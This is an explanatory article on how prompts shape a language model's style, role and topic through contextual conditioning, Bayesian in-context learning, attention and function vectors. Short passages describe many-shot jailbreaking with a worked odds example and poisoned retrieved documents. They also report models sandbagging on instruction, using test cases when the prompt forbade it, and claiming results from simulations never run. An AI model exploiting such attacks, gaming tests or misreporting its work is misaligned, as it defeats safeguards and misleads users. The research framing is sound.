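# How prompts temporarily shape a language model's style, role and topic

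## What a prompt does to a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some opening text, called a prompt, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the surrounding software picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a conversational interface on top. The prompt strongly influences the output. It can make a model write like a lawyer or a pirate, and a few curt messages from the user can be enough to shorten its answers. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, because training fixes the model's internal numbers and every conversation uses the same ones.

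People often call such changes superficial. The word covers at least five separate claims, and telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### One token at a time

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token input that should be followed by "Berlin". A good model assigns "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. This set of probabilities is the next-token distribution, written p(next token | context), where the vertical bar means "given". The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the token, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and any part of the reply it has already written.

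To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The software then adds this token to the context, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the reply is complete. Vassar College (2025) teaches this procedure as "conditional generation". In the formal description in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026), the model predicts from only the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number.

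The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a reply of three tokens A, B and C:

p(A, B, C | context) = p(A | context) × p(B | context, A) × p(C | context, A, B)

The probability of each token in an answer depends on the original context and on the answer's earlier tokens, so one sentence at the top of a conversation can affect the whole answer. Suppose a prompt about pirates makes a reply more likely to open with "Arr". If it does, "Arr" becomes part of the context and makes a pirate-like second word even more likely. If the reply opened with "The" instead, the same model and prompt would produce a slightly different continuation.

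### What stays fixed and what changes

A language model's weights are the numbers that training fixes. They define the model and are the same for everyone who uses it. Its activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights as it processes a particular text. A different prompt produces different activations but leaves the weights unchanged.

Developers can shape a model's character in three ways. In *Lecture 13* of his course on post-training, Lambert ranks them by increasing effect and effort: writing a prompt, adding to the activations while the model runs (steering), and training the desired character into the weights.

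Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Lambert's *Lecture 1* shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of such facts might. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) uses a plea from someone overwhelmed with work as its test sentence, and stresses that a base model is not broken when it fails to offer advice. The model is continuing the text, and nothing has marked that text as a conversation.

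A prompt can do part of what post-training does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by the user's request. The most likely continuation was then a helpful answer. Post-training makes such answers the norm by giving the model a default assistant, which is the persona, or character, that its output expresses when nobody has asked for another.

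### A chat is one long text

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, in which special markers show where each message starts and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model continues this sequence just as a base model does. Each model learns its markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and either one performs much worse with the wrong set. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. If the software leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

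The model's input usually begins with a system prompt, text from the developer that sets a role and rules. Like the messages after it, it is a sequence of tokens with a marker in front, but post-training teaches the model to give it special weight.

The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models shows what a model receives on the second turn of a conversation. A user asks for 2 + 2, gets the answer, and then writes "What about 9 / 2?" The software sends the model one string containing the first question, the first answer, the new question and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The string leaves out the reasoning that the model wrote before its first answer, because OpenAI tells developers to drop it at that point. So the model's record of a conversation is whatever text the software sends it. Some products also save notes from one session and insert them into the next,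 which carries text over without changing the weights.

### One question, three contexts

When the context contains only the question "Why is the sky blue?", a post-trained model will usually give the textbook answer. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the answer is that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. The three examples here each put a different text before the question. Their replies are illustrations, but the pirate reply has a real counterpart.

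In the first case, Hugging Face used a system prompt to tell Zephyr-7B to be a friendly chatbot that always answers like a pirate, then asked it how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply began with "Matey", explained that helicopters are flying machines, offered "a hearty plate o' grog" as an example of real food, and concluded that the number was none. Apart from treating grog as food, the reply had the same substance as the default assistant's would have. The pirate would likewise answer the sky question by explaining Rayleigh scattering. The prompt affects role by changing which persona the output expresses.

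In the second case there is no system prompt. The user has been writing messages of three or four words, without capitals, and now types "why sky blue". The user hasn't asked for a short answer, but the reply may well be a single line about air scattering blue light. The context has changed the style, which includes length, vocabulary, grammar, tone and layout.

In the third case, the user has spent twenty messages on landscape painting in oils before asking the same question, "Why is the sky blue?" The model may now discuss cobalt pigment and why a painter lightens the sky towards the horizon, or it may start with physics and end with distant hills. The earlier messages affect the topic of the reply, including which meaning of an ambiguous question it addresses.

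The effects on style, role and topic overlap. A change of role nearly always changes the style, and it can also change the topic. A model playing a pirate, for example, uses a pirate's vocabulary and tends to mention the sea. The effects are still worth separating because a prompt can change one without changing the others, as when the terse user got the same physics from the same assistant in fewer words.

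### Contextual conditioning

Prompts shape style, role and topic through contextual conditioning, which is the effect of the text already in the context on what the model writes next, with the weights unchanged. Researchers can observe it by keeping the model and the question fixed, adding or removing other text, and comparing p(reply | question) with p(reply | added text, question). One pair of replies is weak evidence because the software draws tokens at random, so a difference between them may be chance. A proper comparison needs many replies or the probabilities themselves. The effect comes from training on next-token prediction, which, according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025), makes models sensitive to any hint that reduces uncertainty about the next token.

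"Conditioning" here has its meaning from probability theory, which is also how Marks and colleagues use it when they speak of conditioning a base model to produce helpful replies. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) define a related term, "contextual sensitivity", as a model's ability to adapt its predictions to the context it has at the time of use. They also find that for some questions, a false or contrary assertion in the context never changes the answer, no matter how often it is repeated. A context can therefore shift the probabilities without changing the most likely answer.

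"Conditioning" is also a term in psychology, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw on that history in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*. They use "context conditioning" for something narrower than the general effect of a prompt: an outsized response to small amounts of new or unusual text. In one of their two studies, examples of non-standard Swahili that filled less than 5% of the context improved how a model handled language from Kenyan communities. In the other, biased or malicious passages among retrieved documents, often under 3% of them, led to toxic or privacy-violating output. Zhang and colleagues compare this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that had accompanied food, and describe it with an equation from the study of animal learning.

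They offer the comparison as an analogy, not as a claim that the process is the same. A dog learns through repeated pairings and retains what it learned after the experiment, whereas a language model responds to a cue the first time it appears in the context, and its weights do not update during use, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### Five claims in one word

The word "superficial" entered this field through the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis never had a precise definition, so its supporters argue for it on unrelated grounds and its critics attack different versions of it. The word is similarly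 ambiguous when applied to prompts. A system prompt that tells a shop's chatbot to refuse every refund leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it stops customers from getting their money back. Whether that change is superficial depends on which of the following claims the speaker means.

**Nothing is stored in the weights.** On this reading, a prompted change is superficial because the model's weights are the same afterwards as before. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe one version of this argument, that if a well-designed prompt can make a base model follow instructions with every weight frozen, the model must already have had the ability. This leaves open how much the prompt changes the computation while the model is using it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a model with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without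 the context but with a small, temporary change to some of its weights.

One claim is that a prompt changes how a model talks but not what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) told models to be agreeable, then gave them a personality questionnaire and a task that measured how readily they gave in to a user's opinion. The instruction changed the questionnaire scores a lot but hardly changed how readily the models gave in. People who make this claim expect the same pattern with other prompts.

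Two predictions are that an assigned persona weakens as a conversation gets longer and that it disappears when a new session starts with an empty context. Lambert writes that using prompting to set a model's character "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

**The effect stays within the prompted subject.** If a prompt asks for careless code, the claim is that the model writes worse code but still answers a medical question later in the same conversation as it usually would. Training, by contrast, can spread a narrow lesson to other subjects. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to programming.

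An observer may learn nothing new about a model from behavior that its prompt requested. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on deceptive AI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues discuss a study in which a system prompt told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the model did. They object that the result fits a much duller hypothesis, that models tend to follow instructions. They compare the model to an accomplished actor, who can play an autocrat or a gangster convincingly without revealing anything about their own desires or how they behave offstage.

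## Why next-token prediction produces adaptation to context

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, the loss. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a training text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position i in the text. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models from scratch on this objective, and pretraining for large models uses it too. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits at 1/4, and about ten bits at 1/1000.

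Authors, styles and subjects all help to predict words, although the loss formula has no terms for them. Suppose half the documents in a training set use British spelling and half use American, and the next word is either "colour" or "color". A model that doesn't use the earlier text can do no better than give each spelling a probability of 50%, so its loss is one bit every time. Now suppose "favourite" appeared two paragraphs back, and writers stick to one spelling 95% of the time. A model that uses this clue gives "colour" a probability of 95%, and its average loss is about 0.29 bits. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it favours weights that use the clue. Distinguishing a recipe from a contract, or an angry letter from a polite one, lowers the loss in the same way.

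A trained model keeps using such clues, often even when the user has asked it to ignore them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. The models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of them at the first attempt. When the prompt also contained the tests that would check the code, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, including in runs where the prompt forbade using the tests. These models had also been through post-training, so the result can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

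### Inferring a hidden source

There is a standard way to write this down. Let x be the context, y a possible continuation, and c the hidden source of the text, which might be a persona, a genre or a task. A reader of x never sees c and has to infer it. The rules of probability give:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y, c | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

The first step adds up every source that could have produced the text. The second splits each term into the probability of the source given the context, and the probability of the continuation given both. If the source captures everything in x that matters for y, then x drops out of one factor:

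p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

That simplification is crude for a chatbot, since an answer about the sky depends on the question as well as on whether a pirate is giving it. It works better if c stands for "a pirate answering this question". The remaining factor comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

Here p(c) is the prior, the probability of source c before any text is observed, and p(x | c) is the likelihood, the probability that source c would produce text x.

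Suppose the context implies a 90% chance that the speaker is a pirate and a 10% chance that it is the default assistant. If pirates open with "Arr" 30% of the time and the default assistant does so 0.01% of the time, the probability of "Arr" is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 27%. If a different context lowers the chance of a pirate to 1%, the probability of "Arr" falls to about 0.3%, even though pirates open with it just as often.

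The sum gives the output of an ideal predictor for text drawn from a mixture of sources. Training pushes a network towards the same output by whatever internal means are available, chiefly the attention circuits that let later tokens draw on earlier ones. The sum can therefore describe a model whose weights contain no list of sources.

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain why GPT-3 could learn from a list of examples in its prompt, when nobody had trained it to do so and natural text contains few such lists. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish".

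Xie and colleagues base their explanation on the coherence of real documents. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. The same inference lets it identify the pattern in a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. Such a list is still an odd document, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and much of the proof deals with that mismatch. Xie and colleagues show that the inference still works if each example adds more information about the hidden concept than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. Under that condition, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

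The proof makes strong assumptions about both the data and the model. It assumes that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators that step between unseen states and emit a token at each step, and that the language model matches the training distribution perfectly. Xie and colleagues supported the proof with experiments on artificial data generated in the same way. Two kinds of network learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger models learned better from examples even when their training loss was no lower, a result the theory does not cover.

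Later theory has relaxed some of these assumptions. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), for instance, gives error bounds for a finite number of training prompts of finite length. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, correctly notes that Xie and colleagues proved no theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. For such prompts, the account is a hypothesis to be tested by deriving predictions and checking them on real models.

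### Why behaviour can stay flat and then switch

One prediction is that a persona becomes more likely with each example of it in the prompt. Suppose a persona accounts for one text in a thousand, so its prior odds are 1 to 999. If the prompt contains answers that are each twice as likely to come from the persona as from anything else, each answer doubles the persona's odds. After ten answers, the odds are 1024 to 999, a probability of about 51%.

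Evidence may also accumulate more slowly, for example because later examples largely repeat the information in earlier ones. If the number of doublings grows as the square root of the number of examples, the same ten doublings take 100 examples.

| Doublings of the odds | Examples needed, one doubling each | Examples needed, square-root growth | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
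| 5 | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 51% |
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 80% |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 97% |

The first five doublings of the odds multiply them by 32 but add only three percentage points to the probability, so somebody watching the output would see almost no change. Going from eight doublings to twelve adds sixty points. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount at every doubling, and the S-shape comes entirely from converting odds into a probability, which is odds / (1 + odds). If the number of doublings grows as the square root of the number of examples, a developer who gave up after 25 examples would have stopped at a probability of 3%, though it would pass 50% at 100 examples.

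Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models follow such a curve. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Each set corresponds to a persona that post-training makes unlikely, defined by psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" to half the questions in each set and "no" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing.

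The prompts contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. Bigelow and colleagues then read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated the work on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using the instruction-tuned version of each. In many runs they also steered the model, by adding to its activations a vector that pointed towards the persona or away from it. They fitted the results with this equation:

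log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log odds of the persona c given the context x. On the right, b is the log of the prior odds and N is the number of examples. The constant γ sets how much evidence the examples supply, and α sets how sharply that evidence is discounted as examples accumulate. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log odds. In the square-root case above, b is log(1/999) (about −6.9), γ is log 2 (about 0.69), α is 1/2, and m is zero.

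Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the likelier source:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the square-root case, a prompt needs about 99 examples (N*). Steering the activations to supply half of the missing log odds cuts this to about 25, because N* is proportional to the square of the remaining gap.

The measured curves had the predicted S-shape. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the model's probabilities on held-out data, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The predicted and observed switching points had correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. Steering towards the persona shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples, and steering away shifted it towards more. Steering changed the log-odds by roughly the same amount regardless of how many examples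 the prompt contained. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change to the prior and examples as evidence.

### How much the fit shows

These correlations are high, but the held-out data came from the same personas used in the fitting, at steering strengths the fitting had not used. The correlations don't show that the equation could predict the curve of a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many questions, and report that the equation describes these better than it describes the raw responses.

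The discount α deserves more suspicion than it gets, because it is an empirical correction to an otherwise Bayesian equation. Exact Bayesian updating on independent examples counts the evidence from each one in full, which means α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount because earlier studies had found that models gain less and less from additional examples.

Having small models choose between "Yes" and "No" is also very different from having a conversation. In further tests from the same paper, Llama-3.1-70B gave the same correlation of 0.98 and switched after only a few examples. A task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news, gave 0.96 but needed many more examples. For traits that models express readily anyway, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. Very strong steering broke the pattern,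 and the probability went to 50% even with a long run of examples. None of these tests involved open-ended writing, where a persona can show itself in many ways.

A good fit to an S-curve is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation in particular, because other formulas draw similar curves. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas, including the Bayesian one, on small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to whole curves, all four had nearly the same average error, between 2.7% and 2.8% of the mean value, and the Bayesian formula was marginally the worst. In a more demanding test, still on toy models, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of each curve and extended it over the rest. The Bayesian formula then had the lowest error, 4.9%, against 6.2% for the next best.

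### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Coin flips provide a cleaner test because the right answer is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked several open models to predict flips. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever weighting the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated bias was extreme. Examples worked better than statements. Three sample flips improved the predictions considerably, although even a hundred didn't bring them fully in line with the correct probability.

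In another test, the coin's chance of heads changed halfway through from 75% to 25%. A Bayesian calculation that weighted all flips equally had the right general shape but did not track the models' predictions. A version that gradually discounted older flips fitted almost perfectly in some cases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors and that their updating is broadly sound.

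The sharpest criticism comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tests for the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor must have this property when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, its forecast must stay the same on average after it updates on data it generated itself. Suppose we know nothing about a coin except that it has landed heads once. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. If the predictor simulates that flip, it gets heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. A predictor whose average forecast changes is treating data it generated as new evidence.

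Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4, for such movement by giving them a set of observations and letting them generate more. When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models generated 25 more, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and suggest instruction tuning as one possible reason for the GPT models' difficulties.

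This seems decisive against the exact version of the hypothesis. Two replies are relevant to the separate question of how much it matters for prompts.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations and ask how much they worsen predictions. An exact Bayesian ignores the order of interchangeable examples, while a transformer's predictions can change when the examples are shuffled. Chlon and colleagues trace this sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence. They then measured how many more bits per prediction two Qwen models needed than an exact Bayesian. After 256 examples, the excess was 0.020 and 0.011 bits for two-way outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 for four-way ones. Predicting a fair coin flip takes at least one bit on average, so the excess is a percent or two. The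 models therefore predicted nearly as well as an exact Bayesian in these tests, which used simple symbol sequences and blended the models' predictions with a 1% share of uniform guessing.

The other reply comes from a test on ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. The model's answer probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

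Another reason not to apply the coin-flip standard to chat is that the order of messages carries information. A user who writes formally for ten messages and then casually for two has probably changed register, and a predictor that gave all twelve messages equal weight would be less accurate. The tendency to discount older evidence that Gupta and colleagues found makes predictions worse for a coin with a fixed bias, but may improve them for a person.

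*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) takes the mixed results to mean that Bayesian behaviour need not hold uniformly, and points to varied pretraining data and prompt design as sources of the departures. The newest experiments are consistent with this, though they measure the probabilities that a model writes out when asked for them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a starting set of probabilities and a series of experimental results about invented proteins, then asked for updated probabilities. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. The newer ones often named the most likely protein correctly but gave it too much or too little probability.

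Models that could reason in writing first came close to the exact answer. On a version too hard to solve with a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code, and models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. So a model can apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but this doesn't show whether its next-token probabilities follow the rule implicitly. Only the implicit use is relevant to why a prompt changes a model's style.

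A side result from Filbry and colleagues shows a model's later answers agreeing with earlier ones in the same chat. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as outcomes of which exactly one must happen. When they put each question in a separate chat, more than half the sets of answers broke the rules of probability for nearly every model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, so that the earlier answers were in the context, the failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for a Gemma model.

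### Whether a chatbot is still predicting text

The loss argument applies to pretraining, but most people use models that have also had post-training. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the probability of replies that people prefer. Its objective has no term for predicting what a writer would have put next. If a model trained this way is no longer a predictor of text, the loss argument might no longer explain its sensitivity to context.

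Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF makes language models worse at next-token prediction. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, news and chat transcripts. The chat versions predicted the next token worse on all nine, even the transcripts. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

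RLHF models were much better at predicting their own output. On that output, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models stayed well below 0.7 on theirs. The RLHF models' replies were also more alike. When Li and colleagues drew 100 replies to the same prompt, about a quarter of them, on average, shared a sentence-length stretch of text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has to write long, coherent answers benefits from making its later text predictable, and that this conflicts with predicting text written by others. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap may differ in current ones.

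The probabilities of a post-trained model are therefore a poor estimate of what people would write. They are still conditioned on the context, though, and the network that computes them started from pretrained weights. The S-curves of Bigelow and colleagues all came from instruction-tuned models. Post-training seems to change the prior most. When Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour but could learn it from examples just as well.

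This explains many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In the worked example, post-training has lowered the starting odds from perhaps 1:999 to 1:1,000,000. If each example still doubles the odds, the attacker needs ten more examples to offset that change.

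## How attention turns earlier text into changed output

A line about pirates at the top of a prompt can make "Arr" more likely hundreds of tokens later, so the network must carry information from that line to the later text. Transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, do this with a mechanism called attention.

### Inside one block

A transformer converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks and 1,024 heads in total.

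A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head compares the query there with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Each comparison gives a score, the dot product of the two vectors, which is larger when they point in similar directions. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

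weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the length of each key. The head multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose three positions hold "pirate", "please" and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At the marker, a head produces scores of 2, 0 and 0 after division by √d. The exponentials are about 7.4, 1 and 1, so "pirate" gets 79% of the weight and the other two positions share the rest. The marker therefore receives mostly the value from "pirate". If the prompt contained "lawyer" instead, the same three matrices would produce a different key and value, so the marker would receive a different vector.

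The block adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at the position. The feed-forward layer multiplies this sum by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. The block then adds the result to the sum. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

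### Induction heads

Researchers have worked out what some attention heads compute, and they understand induction heads best. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a story mentions "Captain Varga" once and later repeats the word "Captain", the head makes "Varga" more likely to follow.

At the first mention, a head in an early block, called a previous-token head, copies information about "Captain" into the vector at the next position, "Varga". When the model reaches the second "Captain", the induction head in a later block produces a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Captain". "Varga" is such a position, so it gets most of the attention weight. The value from that position then makes "Varga" more likely as the next token.

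An induction head can't work without an earlier head, called a previous-token head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, explains this with the sequence ABCAB. The next token should be C, but the induction head can find C only if the previous-token head has already marked it as the token that came after B.

The circuit works even on pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, and researchers use this property to detect it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They score each head by how much of its attention goes to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would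 score about 0.01.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The evidence was strong for small models made only of attention layers. Removing the heads from these models damaged their use of context, and the heads appeared abruptly during training, just as the models became much better at using context. For large models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, which they acknowledged could have other causes.

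Feed-forward layers can also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the strongest induction head from a 70-million-parameter model lowered its score on a copying test by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward layer in the same block lowered it by 2.16.

Some induction heads copy meaning instead of exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word or its meaning, as in translation. When they removed the token-copying heads that operate alongside these, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A prompt's wording and its content can therefore influence the reply by separate routes. Researchers have also linked particular heads to contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable merely because it appeared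 earlier.

### Function vectors

Copying can't explain every effect of a prompt. Given "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:", a model answers "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. The examples must have produced something inside the network that represents "give the capital".

Two groups isolated such a thing in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called it a task vector, and Todd and colleagues called it a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Todd and colleagues' method has three steps:

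1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
3. Add up the averages of the heads that raised it most. The sum is the function vector.

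Adding this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network makes the model perform the task on a new word, even when the prompt contains no examples. The heads that supply the vector attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Some of them are also induction heads, but others show no induction behaviour on repeated random tokens.

Written instructions produce function vectors too. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples. The vectors worked considerably better in post-trained models than in base models, although a vector from a post-trained model could also steer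 its base version.

Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were shared in the 3B model and four in the 8B model. A system prompt that describes a style may therefore work through partly different mechanisms than samples of that style, even if the replies look alike. This fits the coin-flip experiments, in which base models learned a coin's bias from sample flips, but a written statement of the bias had little effect.

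A function vector also encodes more than the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for "give the opposite" from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. They then added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without a vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%.

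The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples mainly made the beginnings of French words more likely. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in its source prompts began with one. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent the relation similarly across formats. Vectors built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, though their effects were generally smaller across all the tasks.

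The activations that most strongly affect the answer mix information about the task with information about the examples' form. This is probably one reason a model given examples of a task also copies their language and layout without being asked.

### Which heads matter more in large models

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Because some heads score highly as both types, they left the top function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa.

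In models above a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads did about as little damage as disabling heads at random. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 proposal comes from using different measures. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

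A newer comparison found similar results. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three 3-billion-parameter models: an ordinary one, one that grew during training by copying its own layers, and one that runs a group of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, while induction heads mattered more for the improvement between early and late tokens.

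They also measured the damage at each position in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The damage from disabling function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. Induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in the two models with unusual designs, but function-vector heads mattered more throughout in the ordinary model.

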